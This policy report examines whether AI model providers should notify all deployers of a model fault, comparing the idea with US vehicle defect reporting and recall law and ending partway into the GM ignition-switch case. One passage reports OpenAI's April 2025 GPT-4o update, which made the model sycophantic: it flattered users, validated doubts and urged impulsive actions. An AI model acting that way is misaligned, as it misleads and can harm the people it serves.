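# Should AI model providers have to tell every customer about an incident? Lessons from vehicle defect reporting

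## What would the duty require, and why tell customers who have seen no harm?

Most organisations that put artificial intelligence into a product pay a company such as Anthropic, Google or OpenAI for access to a model instead of building their own. The same model can be used in a bank's help desk, a clinic's note-taking software and several hundred other products, and a fault in the model may affect them all. A law could require the supplier to tell every customer using the model when it learns of a fault, including customers who have seen no harm.

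Vehicle manufacturers have long had a comparable duty. In the United States, a manufacturer that finds a safety defect has to report it to the vehicle safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), and notify the owners of the affected vehicles, most of whom have never had any trouble with the part. Since Congress passed the TREAD Act in 2000, manufacturers have also had to send NHTSA regular counts of claims and complaints, to help it spot defects nobody has declared. Some manufacturers have notoriously concealed defects in the quarter of a century since then. Anyone drafting a similar rule for AI can learn from that record.

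### The terms

In this report, a provider is an organisation that develops an AI model and supplies it to others, and a deployer is an organisation that uses the model in its own product, service or operations. One company can be both, as Anthropic is when it supplies its Claude models to other firms through a programming interface (API) and uses the same models in its own programming assistant, Claude Code. Cloud companies also resell access to models, so a provider may not have the names of everyone who depends on its model.

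An incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm or, under some definitions, nearly did. Laws differ considerably on which incidents must be reported. A fault is a property of the model, or of the system that serves it, that can produce incidents, whether or not any has happened. The field's own terms overlap more. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which compares 12 existing systems for reporting AI problems, uses "flaw" for any conditions or behaviour that allow a breach of a policy on safety, security or other unwanted effects. It defines both "hazard" and "vulnerability" as a set of conditions that may lead to an incident, and explains that safety engineers prefer one word and security professionals the other. Anyone drafting the duty mainly needs to distinguish an event from the condition behind it. If the duty begins only with an event, a provider that finds a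 fault in its own testing can keep quiet about it until it causes an incident.

A model version is an identifiable release of a model, including the serving configuration where that changes the model's behaviour. The serving configuration is everything between the trained model and the customer: the hardware, the software that routes requests to it, the system prompt (the model's standing instructions), and the setting for how long the model reasons before it answers. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need this kind of detail to fix anything. Claude, for example, comes in several families, versions and modes, and people reach it through a website, an API or another company's product. Most reporting forms have a field only for the model's name or leave the rest to free text. A notice this vague would alarm deployers running an unaffected version, and affected deployers could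 not tell that it applied to them.

A cross-customer notice is a message from a provider to every deployer of an affected model version, including those that have seen no harm. An upstream report is a message from a deployer to the provider about an incident or a suspected fault.

### Three duties that are easy to confuse

Suppose clinics use a model to summarise consultations, the model very occasionally drops the word "not", and a patient takes a drug the doctor had ruled out.

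If providers must report the incident to a regulator, the regulator can investigate or look for similar cases, but other clinics using the same model learn nothing unless the regulator passes the news on. If providers must tell the customer who was harmed, that clinic can look after the patient and check its other records. If providers must tell every exposed customer, the news also reaches clinics where no summary has gone wrong yet and clinics where one has but nobody noticed. It reaches customers in other fields too, such as a law firm that uses the same model on witness interviews and may not expect a clinic's incident to concern it.

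A company can carry out any one of these duties without carrying out the other two. The evidence on voluntary reporting suggests that information does not spread by itself. Eight of the 12 reporting systems that Longpre and colleagues compared coordinate with other organisations in some form, but the organisations that receive reports do not share them by default. A researcher who finds a flaw common to many AI systems therefore has to report it to each company separately. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) proposes disclosure centres that route reports by tag, so that a company could subscribe to everything labelled "Llama 3.3". That would help a deployer that knows about the centres and knows which model its software vendor bought. A cross-customer duty gives the job of passing on the information to the provider, which knows what it changed and usually knows who its paying customers are.

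A false alarm can also do more harm under a duty to tell customers than under a duty to tell a regulator. A regulator can simply file it, but if it goes to several hundred businesses, some may switch off a product that was working properly.

### What each side can see

A deployer sees only its own users and setting. The clinic knows that a summary went into a patient's record and may eventually hear that the patient fell ill, but it doesn't know whether the same thing happened elsewhere. The provider deals with many deployers and knows that it changed the model last Tuesday, but the faulty summary looked like any other to the provider, and the harm usually comes later and somewhere else.

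The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the president on such policy, concluded that information has to move in both directions. NTIA's *Ensure Accountability Across the AI Lifecycle and Value Chain* (2024) calls for developers to tell deployers about intended uses, and for deployers to tell developers about refinements and actual impacts. What deployers tell developers is an upstream report. What developers tell deployers falls short of a cross-customer notice, because a statement of intended uses comes with the product, before a fault turns up.

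A fault can cause many harms in total while most deployers see none. Suppose the dropped "not" causes harm once in 200,000 requests, and 400 deployers each send 50,000 requests a month. Across all 20 million requests, the expected number of harms is 100 a month, but for each deployer it is only 0.25. If the harms occur independently, the number each deployer sees follows a Poisson distribution, the standard formula for counts of rare, unconnected events. Each deployer then has a 1 − e^(−0.25), or about 22%, chance of seeing at least one harm, and an under 3% chance of seeing two or more, which is roughly what it takes for somebody to suspect a pattern. In a typical month, about 312 of the 400 deployers see no harm, 78 see one, and ten or eleven see more than one.

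The 312 customers who have seen no harm are the reason for the duty. They have only been lucky so far, because their products contain the same fault as everyone else's. Next month they can expect an average of 0.25 harms each, the same as other customers, or 78 of the 100 expected in total. A provider that warned only the customers already harmed would do nothing to prevent more than three quarters of next month's expected harm.

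The provider may not be able to tell that there is a fault, because other problems, such as a bad microphone or a doctor's slip of the tongue, produce similar complaints. Suppose these other problems cause 60 complaints a month across all deployers, and the fault adds another 100. A provider that saw every complaint would almost certainly notice the rise from 60 to 160. But if only 5% of complaints reach the provider, it can expect 8 in a month with the fault, compared with the usual 3.

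Eight reports in a month, against a normal level of three, would be a decent signal if the provider were watching a single kind of complaint, because chance alone yields 8 or more in only about 1.2% of months. But a real provider watches many kinds. With 25 independent categories at the same normal level, at least one reaches 8 by chance in about 26% of months, and a provider that wrote to all 400 customers each time would be raising a false alarm. It would also miss some real faults, because when a fault is real and the provider expects 8 reports, it receives fewer than 8 about 45% of the time.

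The provider could settle the matter by waiting. Over three months it would expect 24 reports against a normal 9, an excess that chance alone would produce about once in 40,000 such periods, but by then the fault would have caused about 300 harms. Better reporting by deployers would settle it sooner. If 10% of complaints reached the provider instead of 5%, it would expect 16 reports in a month against a normal 6, and a false alarm of that size would appear in at least one of the 25 categories in about 1.3% of months. A duty to notify customers therefore depends heavily on whether deployers report to the provider, and a law that requires only customer notification may leave the provider without reliable evidence to pass on.

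The example gives all 400 deployers the same exposure, which is an important simplification. A real fault may affect one deployer fifty times and most of the others not at all. That deployer would then notice the fault quickly without any pooling, and telling the others would do less good.

### Faults that reached many deployers at once

In the best-documented case, three bugs in the systems that serve Anthropic's Claude made its answers worse between August and early September 2025. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) reports that one of them, a routing error, sent some requests for the Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for a different context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once). The error affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests when it began on 5 August and 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. About 30% of the people using Claude Code in that period had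 at least one message go to the wrong kind of server.

The other two bugs overlapped with it. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), a misconfiguration on one type of chip corrupted answers from Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 for four days in late August and from Sonnet 4 for about nine days. A latent compiler bug affected a smaller model, Haiku 3.5, for almost two weeks.

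Exposure to the routing error varied widely between platforms. Anthropic also supplies Claude through two cloud services, Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud's Vertex AI. By Anthropic's count, the error peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Bedrock and stayed under 0.0004% on Vertex AI, so two deployers using the same model could have been affected quite differently in August.

Anthropic told its customers through a public status page, which they had to know to check. *Model output quality* (2025), the series of notices on that page, has an entry from 9 September, five weeks after the routing error began, that describes two bugs, with dates and models, and lists both as resolved. Anthropic added Opus 3 to the affected models on 12 September and closed the incident on 17 September with a link to the postmortem. The notices listed Anthropic's own website, developer console, API and Claude Code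 as affected, but not Vertex AI or Bedrock, where the repair took longer. A timeline in FAUN.dev's *Anthropic unveils three infrastructure bugs behind Claude's performance issues* puts the completed routing fix at 16 September on Vertex AI and 18 September on Bedrock. A Bedrock customer who read on 9 September that the Sonnet 4 problem was resolved would still have been nine days away from the completed fix. At a peak of 0.18%, the practical loss was probably small, but a duty to notify "every deployer" would have to reach such customers.

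The bugs took so long to isolate partly because each produced different symptoms on different platforms at different rates. In a passage InfoQ quotes, the company said the mix of reports "didn't point to any single cause". In *Anthropic*, a short commentary on the postmortem, the programmer Simon Willison highlighted two other reasons the company gave. Its evaluations had missed the problem, and its privacy controls limited engineers' access to users' conversations. Anthropic was in much the same position as the provider with 8 reports where it normally has 3. Customers' complaints eventually helped it isolate the bugs. The postmortem shows that one fault can be present in a great many deployments at once, but it counts requests and users rather than injuries or losses, so it doesn't establish how much damage these bugs did.

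OpenAI's trouble with GPT-4o in April 2025 moved faster. An update made the model sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the dates. The company began rolling out the update in ChatGPT on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it could see something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt to limit the effect. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In those few days the update had gone to a product that 500 million people used each week, according to OpenAI's first public statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

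OpenAI expected the change to be subtle, so it made no announcement, and it later conceded that it had given too little detail in its release notes. Users learned of the reversal largely from posts on X by the chief executive, Sam Altman. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reports one from 29 April, in which Altman said that free users already had the old version back and paying users would have it later that day. OpenAI published its full explanation on 2 May. The case is weaker evidence for a cross-customer duty than Anthropic's, because OpenAI was both the provider and the deployer of the product. It does show how little time there may be to notify customers, since a notice that took a week to draft would have arrived after the repair.

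A third episode bears on what counts as a model version. In spring 2026 users complained for weeks that Claude had got worse at programming. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced this to three changes, none of them to the model itself:

| Change | In effect (2026) | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | 4 March to 7 April | Users found the tool less intelligent |
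| Bug in clearing old reasoning from idle sessions | 26 March to 10 April | The model lost track of why it had done things |
| System prompt instruction to keep answers short | 16 to 20 April | A 3% drop on one coding evaluation |

The changes affected Claude Code, Claude Cowork and the Agent SDK, a toolkit that other developers build on, but did not affect the API. A company using Opus 4.6 through the API therefore had no fault, while a company using the same model through the toolkit did. A notice that named only "Opus 4.6" would have misled both. The early complaints were again hard to tell from ordinary grumbling. Anthropic began to investigate in early March, and at first neither its evaluations nor its staff's own use reproduced the problems. It had explained the lower effort setting in a message inside the product, but gave a full account only after the last fix. By then, according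 to Fortune (2026), some customers had cancelled subscriptions and said they felt "gaslit".

### How far one deployer's errors predict another's

Deployers add their own instructions and software to a model, but measurements from 2026 suggest that the instructions alone do little to break the link between one customer's failures and another's.

The closest test comes from programming. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had twelve models solve 224 problems in five programming languages under three styles of prompt: a plain request, a request to reason step by step, and a request for something unconventional. They then checked whether the programs failed the same tests. On their index, where zero means that two programs share no more failures than chance predicts, the average pair scored 2.04.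 Using the same style of prompt for both programs, rather than different styles, changed the score by only 0.03, while using the same model changed it by 0.36. The effect of sharing a model grew to 0.78 on edge cases, the inputs at the limits of what a problem allows. Rare harms may well arise from similar inputs, so this last figure is the most relevant to a notice duty. However, contest problems are very different from clinical work, and most of the twelve models are now well behind the most capable ones.

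*Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* (2026) reports something similar for ordinary questions. The researchers asked seven models 60 questions about public rules and services, in English and Chinese, without naming a country, and recorded which country's rules each answer assumed. Varying the system prompt across three conditions changed how firmly a model committed to a single country, but the language of the question still affected which country it chose. A deployer therefore can't rely on writing its own system prompt to avoid a fault like this.

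Some evidence from the newest models points the other way. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a Google benchmark of 544 elementary tasks, groups the tasks into families of four near-identical prompts. Among the top 12 models, between 61% and 85% of the families with any failure had exactly one failing prompt, and the model solved the other three on all six attempts. A model that lacked the underlying ability would be expected to fail all four. So a fault may be present in every deployment but surface only where users phrase a request in a certain way, which weakens the assumption of equal exposure in the example above. A deployer that receives a notice could also test its own paraphrase of the problem, get a correct answer and wrongly conclude that it is unaffected. Even testing the exact wording may not reveal the fault, since about half of the shortfall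 in the benchmark's strictest score came from prompts that a model got right on some attempts and wrong on others.

Errors cross from one provider's models to another's as well. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models on a large multiple-choice test. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, where random guessing would give a third. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even with different makers. Later figures point the same way:

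- On questions of Colombian law, models that erred picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, according to *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026). A majority vote of 15 models did worse than the best single one.
- *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) gives an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of models from three providers. Human forecasters typically show 0.1 to 0.3.
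- In one family of spatial puzzles, 15 of the 18 models that Kelly and colleagues tested failed the same prompt, while the other three prompts gave hardly any trouble.

Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, conclude that models from different providers or with different architectures will not necessarily fail independently. But they found that groups of five models chosen for differences in how they compose text gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers under majority vote than equally capable groups.

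A deployer that responds to a notice by switching to a competitor may encounter the same fault there, and the competitor's other customers will have had no notice, because the duty covers only the original provider's customers. This matters more for errors that models pick up from similar training data, which can appear in any provider's models, than for a routing error in Anthropic's servers, which cannot occur at Google.

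In hiring, language models can cause harm that individual deployers cannot see even in principle. Kim and colleagues simulated employers that each interview the top quarter of applicants as ranked by a language model. If 20 employers ranked people independently, well under 1% of applicants would get no interview anywhere. With 20 different models doing the ranking, about 20% got none, and the share was higher still when every employer used the same model. *Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) compares ten open models before and after post-training, the stage at which developers shape a raw model into a usable assistant. The share of applicants whom all ten rejected rose from 5.6% to 17.3%, and the post-trained models called back older applicants less often. Some of that agreement comes from models getting better at spotting weak applications. But where it comes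 from bias, each employer sees only one unremarkable rejection, and no applicant files a complaint about being rejected everywhere. However diligent deployers are, their reports to the provider will not catch this, so someone has to compare results across deployers.

### Where the comparison with vehicles fits, and where it strains

The comparison works best for a shared part. Carmakers buy components from common suppliers, so a supplier's mistake can put the same defect into cars of many brands, as happened with Takata's airbags. A failure in one brand is then evidence about the others. Owners get a recall notice because the part is in their car, even if it has never failed them. As with the 312 lucky deployers, the failure is rare and the part is widely used, so a clean record so far is little evidence that next month will be clean too.

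The comparison with vehicle recalls is imperfect, first because the products differ. An airbag inflator stays as the factory made it, and the manufacturer can work out which cars have one. A model can change overnight without its users doing anything. The provider can also restore the old version remotely, so the fault may be gone before a notice arrives, but the clinic would still need the notice. Restoring the old version doesn't correct the summaries already in patients' records with a "not" missing. Only the clinic can find those, and it will not look unless somebody tells it which weeks to check.

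Harm from a model also depends more on how it is used than harm from an inflator does. The missing "not" is a nuisance when a tool drafts advertisements but a danger when it drafts prescriptions, and the provider often does not know which use it is supplying. This is a fair argument for telling all deployers and letting each judge the risk in its own setting. It also makes it hard to limit the law to serious faults, because the provider would have to decide which faults are serious while knowing the least about what its customers are doing.

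## How does US law make vehicle manufacturers report defects and notify owners?

US law has required manufacturers to notify vehicle owners of safety defects since the Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966. Most of their routine reporting to NHTSA began later, in response to a scandal over tyres.

In August 2000 Firestone recalled millions of tyres, many of them on Ford Explorers, because the tread could peel off at speed. Some vehicles had rolled over when this happened, and NHTSA eventually linked the tyres to more than 200 deaths. Ford had already been replacing Firestone tyres in Saudi Arabia and Venezuela, but no US rule required it to tell NHTSA. Neither company had to routinely report the injury claims it received from Americans, either. The TREAD Act (Transportation Recall Enhancement, Accountability, and Documentation) became law on 1 November, less than three months after the recall.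 As NHTSA's *Reporting of Information and Documents About Potential Defects* (2002) explains, the act addressed both gaps by requiring manufacturers to report claims for deaths and serious injuries, data on property damage, and the recalls they ran abroad.

The detailed rules are in Part 579 of title 49 of the Code of Federal Regulations. Manufacturers must give NHTSA three kinds of reports: copies of messages to dealers and owners, notices of foreign campaigns, and early warning reports. In February 2025 NHTSA asked to renew all of this reporting without change.

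### Messages to dealers and owners

Manufacturers often write to their dealers to explain how to fix a rattle or to extend a warranty. Under § 579.5, a manufacturer must send NHTSA a copy of any message about a defect that goes to more than one dealer, distributor, owner or other manufacturer, even if the defect has nothing to do with safety. The copies are due within five working days of the end of the month. This takes little work because the manufacturer doesn't have to write anything new. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Notice and Request for Comment* (2025) estimates five minutes for each of about 17,600 documents a year.

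In a 2016 notice, NHTSA said a change in the law required it to post all these messages on its website, so owners can read bulletins meant for mechanics. Under a similar rule, an AI provider that sent advice about a fault to two or more customers would have to send the regulator a copy, which every other customer could read. Advice sent only to a single large customer would stay private.

### Recalls in other countries

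Section 579.11 covers foreign safety campaigns like Ford's in Saudi Arabia. A manufacturer that decides to run a safety recall or other safety campaign abroad must tell NHTSA within five working days if it sells the same or a substantially similar product in the United States. The same deadline applies when a foreign government orders the campaign, counting from the day the manufacturer receives written notice of the order.

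The regulation, reproduced in the Center for Auto Safety's *Reporting of Information and Communications about Potential Defects*, defines "campaign" and "similar" broadly. A campaign includes safety-related messages to foreign owners or dealers about how to operate, repair or replace a vehicle, so a manufacturer can't avoid reporting by calling a recall something else. Two vehicles are substantially similar if they share a platform, the basic structure underneath. Two pieces of equipment are similar if they have a component in common that does the same job in both, even if the part numbers differ. A law on AI models would also need a test for similarity, because providers can sell one model under several names.

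A manufacturer does not have to report a foreign campaign if it has already reported the same defect in the United States and its US recall is at least as broad, or if the only problem is a label. Each vehicle manufacturer also sends NHTSA a list every November that matches its foreign models to its American ones, so nobody has to work out the matches after a defect appears. NHTSA received an average of 262 foreign campaign reports a year from 2021 to 2023.

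### Early warning reports

Early warning reports make up most of what NHTSA receives. For light vehicles (cars, vans, pickups and the like up to 10,000 pounds), a large manufacturer sends four sorts of information every quarter:

- the number of vehicles it has produced, by model and model year;
- a separate record of each incident in which somebody died or was hurt;
- counts of property damage claims, consumer complaints, warranty claims and field reports;
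- copies of some of the field reports.

Manufacturers report deaths and injuries as incident-level data, meaning that each record describes one event and can be traced to it. A manufacturer must file a record when it receives a claim about a US death or injury, or a notice alleging that a possible defect caused one. A claim counts even if the manufacturer rejects it. The record includes the vehicle's make, model, year and identification number, the date and place, the number of people killed or injured, and up to five codes for the components that allegedly contributed. A death abroad must be reported only if the manufacturer receives a claim about it and the vehicle is similar to one on sale in the United States.

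The counts are aggregate data, so an entry might show 14 warranty claims about the steering of one 2022 model but not what went wrong in any of them. A field report is a written report to the manufacturer about a failure in use, from its own staff, a dealer or a fleet operator. The manufacturer must count all field reports, including any it considers baseless, but only has to send NHTSA copies of those in which its own employees or representatives assess the problem. NHTSA still receives about 106,000 copies a year.

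For light vehicles, the regulation sorts problems into 23 components or systems, such as steering, airbags and seat belts, plus fire and rollover. Some categories are very broad. "Electrical system", for example, covers the battery, fuses, main wiring, starter motor and ignition switch. NHTSA has since added categories for newer equipment, including systems that brake to avoid a collision or keep a car in its lane. Manufacturers count a complaint that mentions two components once under each, and they don't count complaints that fit no category and involve no fire or rollover.

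Reports cover the current model year and the nine before it, so a manufacturer with ten models could send 10,000 counts a quarter (ten models, ten model years, 25 categories and four kinds of count). In the earlier example of an AI provider watching complaints, chance alone pushed a category over the alarm level 1.2% of the time. At that rate, NHTSA would get about 120 false alarms a quarter from this manufacturer. It can't investigate them all, and it uses the reports alongside other data to decide what to investigate. Government auditors later criticised how NHTSA checked and analysed the reports.

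Not every manufacturer has to send all this. The thresholds apply to each kind of vehicle separately, and a company that reached one in either of the previous two years still has to report:

| Who | Size at which full reporting starts | What they report |
|---|---|---|
| Makers of light vehicles, medium-heavy vehicles, motorcycles or trailers | 5,000 a year of that kind | Production, deaths, injuries, counts and field reports |
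| Makers of ambulances and fire engines | 500 a year | The same |
| Makers of buses | 100 a year | The same |
| Makers of child seats | Any number | The same, without property damage |
| Makers of tyres | Any number, with less detail for small batches and some types | Production, deaths, injuries, property damage and warranty adjustments |
| Smaller vehicle makers and makers of other parts | None | Deaths only |

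The threshold was 500 vehicles of any kind until NHTSA changed it in 2009. The thresholds of 5,000, 500 and 100 were still in force in early 2026, according to CustomsMobile's *§ 579.22* and *Reporting of Early Warning Information*, which reproduce the current regulations. The threshold for buses is presumably low because one bus carries many people. An AI law could likewise set its threshold by the number of people exposed to a model instead of the provider's size.

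The last row of the table matters most for AI, because companies that make parts such as airbag inflators or ignition switches for other manufacturers do the job closest to a model provider's. These companies have to report very little. They report an incident only if somebody died and they received the claim or notice, and they don't have to file for a quarter without one. They still have to send copies of their messages about defects and report their foreign campaigns. From 2021 to 2023, parts makers and small vehicle makers together reported an average of ten incidents a year in the United States, out of nearly 6,900 from all manufacturers.

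Carmakers fill part of this gap by reporting failures of the parts they buy. Their counts and incident records have a code for the type of component but no field for the company that made it. If one supplier's inflators failed in six brands of car, NHTSA would receive six unconnected sets of airbag figures and have to find the common supplier some other way. Reports from AI deployers would have the same weakness if they described the harm without naming the model version.

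### How long the information takes to arrive

Quarterly reports are due 60 days after the quarter ends, and copies of field reports are due 15 days later. The deadline for quarterly reports was 30 days until NHTSA's *Reporting of Information and Documents About Potential Defects* (2004) doubled it. The calendar in NHTSA's *Early Warning Reporting* shows that reports for the first quarter of 2026 could arrive as late as 3 June. A complaint that a manufacturer received on 1 January might therefore take five months to reach the regulator, and it would be reported only as part of a total.

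Manufacturers can take far longer to report deaths and injuries, because the reporting period starts when they receive a claim or a notice alleging a defect, not on the day of the crash. For example, NHTSA's 2025 notice on Part 579 describes a fatal crash in 2017 that led to a lawsuit about 27 months later.

The same notice shows that many serious events fall outside the rules. Eric Hein, a member of the public, had sent NHTSA details of crashes in which cars went under the sides of lorry trailers, and alleged that manufacturers had failed to report some of them. The agency reviewed 43 of the fatal crashes. Some of the trailers were too old for the rules to cover, many of the records didn't identify the trailer well enough, and often there was no sign that anyone had made a claim against the trailer's manufacturer. NHTSA found only one crash that seemed to require a report but hadn't been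 reported. It also confirmed that a different trailer manufacturer had failed to submit production figures and counts for several quarters, which it seems to have looked into only because Hein raised it.

All this takes manufacturers fairly little work. NHTSA estimates that 273 manufacturers spend a total of about 51,000 hours a year complying with Part 579, or 188 hours each on average. They only have to search the records they keep in the ordinary course of business, and most companies log complaints and warranty claims anyway. A similar duty would be harder for an AI deployer that doesn't record its model's errors.

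### From a defect decision to a repair

None of these reports automatically leads to a warning for owners. That requires a decision that the vehicle has a safety-related defect. The manufacturer usually makes this decision, but NHTSA can also make it after an investigation and order a recall. A manufacturer isn't supposed to avoid the duty to warn owners by delaying its decision. In litigation against General Motors in the 1980s, a federal court held that the duty also arises when a manufacturer should have decided. But someone then has to prove what the company knew and when.

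Under Part 573, a manufacturer must report to NHTSA within five working days of deciding that a product has a safety defect, even if its investigation is unfinished. For the initial report, NHTSA's *Defect and Noncompliance Responsibility and Reports* (2015) requires only the manufacturer's name, the products that may be affected, and a description of the defect and its risk. The manufacturer must submit the remaining information, and any corrections to the main facts, within five working days of confirming them.

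The full report also has to state how many vehicles might have the defect and what percentage the manufacturer thinks actually do. That percentage can be very low, so the law allows for recalls in which most of the vehicles are fine but their owners still receive the letter. Those owners are like the 312 deployers who had seen no harm, except that the deployers certainly had the fault. The manufacturer also has to explain how the recalled vehicles differ from similar ones it left out, which makes it harder to leave out too many vehicles without anyone noticing.

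The report also includes a chronology of the main events behind the decision, with a summary of the warranty claims and field reports and the dates they arrived. This is the main place where a manufacturer has to show how long the evidence had been building up. About 240 manufacturers file an average of 976 recall reports a year, according to NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2025).

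Part 577 governs the notice to owners and dealers. The manufacturer must send owners a letter by first-class mail within 60 days of its report to NHTSA, describing the defect, the danger and how to get the repair. If the repair isn't ready by then, the manufacturer sends an interim letter and writes again when it is. Only about 3% of recalls now need an interim letter. The letter may not suggest that there is no defect or that the owner's vehicle doesn't have it, since such reassurance could lead owners to do nothing.

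Middlemen also have to pass notices on. A parts maker that sells through independent distributors must instruct them to pass the notice to their retailers within five working days. Companies that lease out vehicles must notify the people who drive them. A law for AI would need a similar rule for cloud services that resell access to models.

Paper letters look dated. Congress told NHTSA to add electronic notice, and the agency proposed a rule in 2016. NHTSA's *Updated Means of Providing Recall Notification* (2025) revises that proposal but does not appear to have become final. Manufacturers would first have to make all reasonable efforts to reach the particular owner electronically, according to a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, *NHTSA Publishes Updated Proposed Rule on Manufacturer Recall Notifications*. AI providers could email most of their direct customers the same day, so they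 would have little reason to copy the 60-day limit.

The remedy is free to the owner and is normally a repair, though the manufacturer can instead replace the vehicle or refund its price. Owners who paid for the same repair before the recall can get their money back, usually if they paid within the year before the manufacturer's report to NHTSA. The manufacturer then files at least eight quarterly progress reports, followed by three annual ones. The regulation's printed text gives the number of quarterly reports as six, but Congress has raised the minimum.

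A private owner can ignore the letter, and many do. The limits on other people are stricter, but uneven:

- A dealer that has received notice of a recall may not sell or lease a new vehicle in its stock until somebody has fixed it.
- Nobody may sell or lease a recalled part, new or used, for installation in a vehicle if it is still usable and hasn't been fixed.
- Since 2016 a rental company with at least 35 vehicles has had to stop renting out a recalled one within 24 hours of receiving the notice, or 48 hours if the notice covers more than 5,000 of its vehicles. It may rent the vehicle again after the repair.
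- No federal rule stops a dealer from selling an unrepaired used car.

The rental rule is the most useful of these for AI. A rental company, like most deployers, supplies a product made by somebody else to people who will never see the manufacturer's letter. Congress decided that notifying the company was not enough and required the company to act as well. Switching off a model is harder to require, though, because a clinic may depend on its model more than a rental company depends on any one car.

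### When several manufacturers install the same part

Section 573.3 sets out who must report when more than one company is involved in a product. In most cases, one report is enough. Either the foreign manufacturer or the importer can file for an imported vehicle, and any of the manufacturers can file for a vehicle built in stages. If a replacement part other than a tyre carries another company's brand, the brand owner's report is enough.

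Original equipment, meaning the parts already in a vehicle when its first buyer takes delivery, has two rules of its own:

- If only one vehicle manufacturer uses the part, a report from either that manufacturer or the parts maker counts for both.
- If more than one vehicle manufacturer has installed the part, everyone has to report. The parts maker files a report on the part, and each vehicle manufacturer files one on the vehicles that contain it. The company that runs the recall files the progress reports.

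If a supplier sells the same defective inflator to three carmakers, NHTSA should receive four reports. The supplier's report doesn't excuse the carmakers, and a report from one carmaker doesn't excuse the supplier or the other two. An undated NHTSA interpretation letter about a defective fan confirms this and adds that the vehicle manufacturers are responsible for the recall and the repair. It was not always obvious to suppliers who had to report what. In April 1983, Berndt was still answering questions from the engine maker Cummins about which reports it had to file (*FMVSR Interpretation*). The rule was last amended in 2003, and the wording in CustomsMobile's *§ 573.3*, checked in February 2026, is the same as in the official text of 2015.

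The parts maker's report must also give the name, business address and telephone number of every manufacturer that bought the defective component to put into new vehicles or equipment. A carmaker reporting a bought-in part must name the company that made it, or the company that supplied it if the carmaker doesn't know the maker. If the carmaker reports first, NHTSA can ask the supplier for its other customers, and if the supplier reports first, NHTSA has a list of the carmakers that should be reporting too.

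Both kinds of company have to report because each knows something the others don't. The supplier knows which carmakers bought the inflators, how many they bought and when it shipped them. It has to keep a list of everyone it notifies, with these details, for five years. But it usually doesn't know who drives the cars. The carmakers know which vehicles have the part and can find the owners through state registration records, but a carmaker may not know who else bought it. Knowledge is split in much the same way between a model provider and its deployers, except that no state keeps a register of the people who use a clinic's software, so a deployer that hasn't kept its own records can't look them up.

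The supplier's duty to name its customers to NHTSA is the closest thing in vehicle law to a cross-customer notice. But neither § 573.3 nor the paragraph on naming purchasers requires the supplier to write to those customers itself. It may well do so, and Part 573 then requires it to send NHTSA copies. Requiring notice only to the regulator can work in an industry with a few dozen large carmakers, all of which NHTSA already knows. An AI regulator that received a list of several hundred deployers, many of them small businesses it had never dealt with, would have to notify them itself or hope that the provider had.

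The supplier's duty to identify its customers also starts only after somebody has decided that the part has a safety defect. While the supplier only suspects a defect, it can keep both the suspicion and the customer list to itself. Other carmakers could otherwise use those months to check their own warranty claims.

### What owners and other manufacturers don't learn

Manufacturers send early warning reports to NHTSA, and the public sees only some of the data in them. Part 512, which covers confidential business information, automatically makes some classes of this data confidential, including warranty claims data, counts of consumer complaints, field reports, and production figures for most products other than light vehicles. The public can see claims about deaths and injuries (without full vehicle identification numbers), counts of property damage claims, and production figures for light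 vehicles. NHTSA also publishes the complaints that drivers send to it directly. Manufacturers can request confidentiality for other material case by case.

NHTSA kept these classes of data confidential because it judged that publishing them would do manufacturers substantial competitive harm. A rival could make use of a detailed history of warranty claims. But warranty claims and field reports are also the most likely to show a problem before anyone is hurt, so the confidential classes contain most of the data that could provide early warning. A carmaker can't look up whether its competitors' customers are complaining about an airbag from the same supplier. Only NHTSA can make that comparison, and if it misses a pattern, nobody else has the data to find it. AI providers would probably make the same argument against publishing complaint rates, and it would have some merit, since competitors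 could use those rates to sell against them.

Owners get no official notice until there is a defect decision. Before then, a manufacturer may have received hundreds of complaints about the steering, and reported them all on time, without having to tell owners anything. Owners might find a service bulletin on NHTSA's website, but only if they looked and the manufacturer had chosen to write one.

There is a decent case for waiting before notifying owners, because most clusters of complaints turn out to be chance or ordinary wear, and owners who got a letter about every cluster would soon start throwing the letters away. But the manufacturer decides when to stop waiting, and it has a strong reason to keep investigating, since declaring a defect means paying to repair every affected vehicle. The law sets deadlines of five working days and 60 days for the steps that follow that decision, but none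 for making it. A model provider can often fix a fault centrally and cheaply, so it has less reason to delay. It would still have to tell several hundred customers that their products had been unreliable, and some of them might leave or sue.

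## Did the early warning data reveal defects early?

In February 2014 General Motors (GM) began recalling cars with an ignition switch that could slip out of the "run" position while the car was moving, sometimes because the driver's knee had touched the key ring. The engine then cut out, and the driver lost power steering, power brakes and airbags. GM eventually recalled 8.7 million vehicles in the United States, and by June 2015 its compensation fund had approved claims for 114 deaths and 229 injuries.

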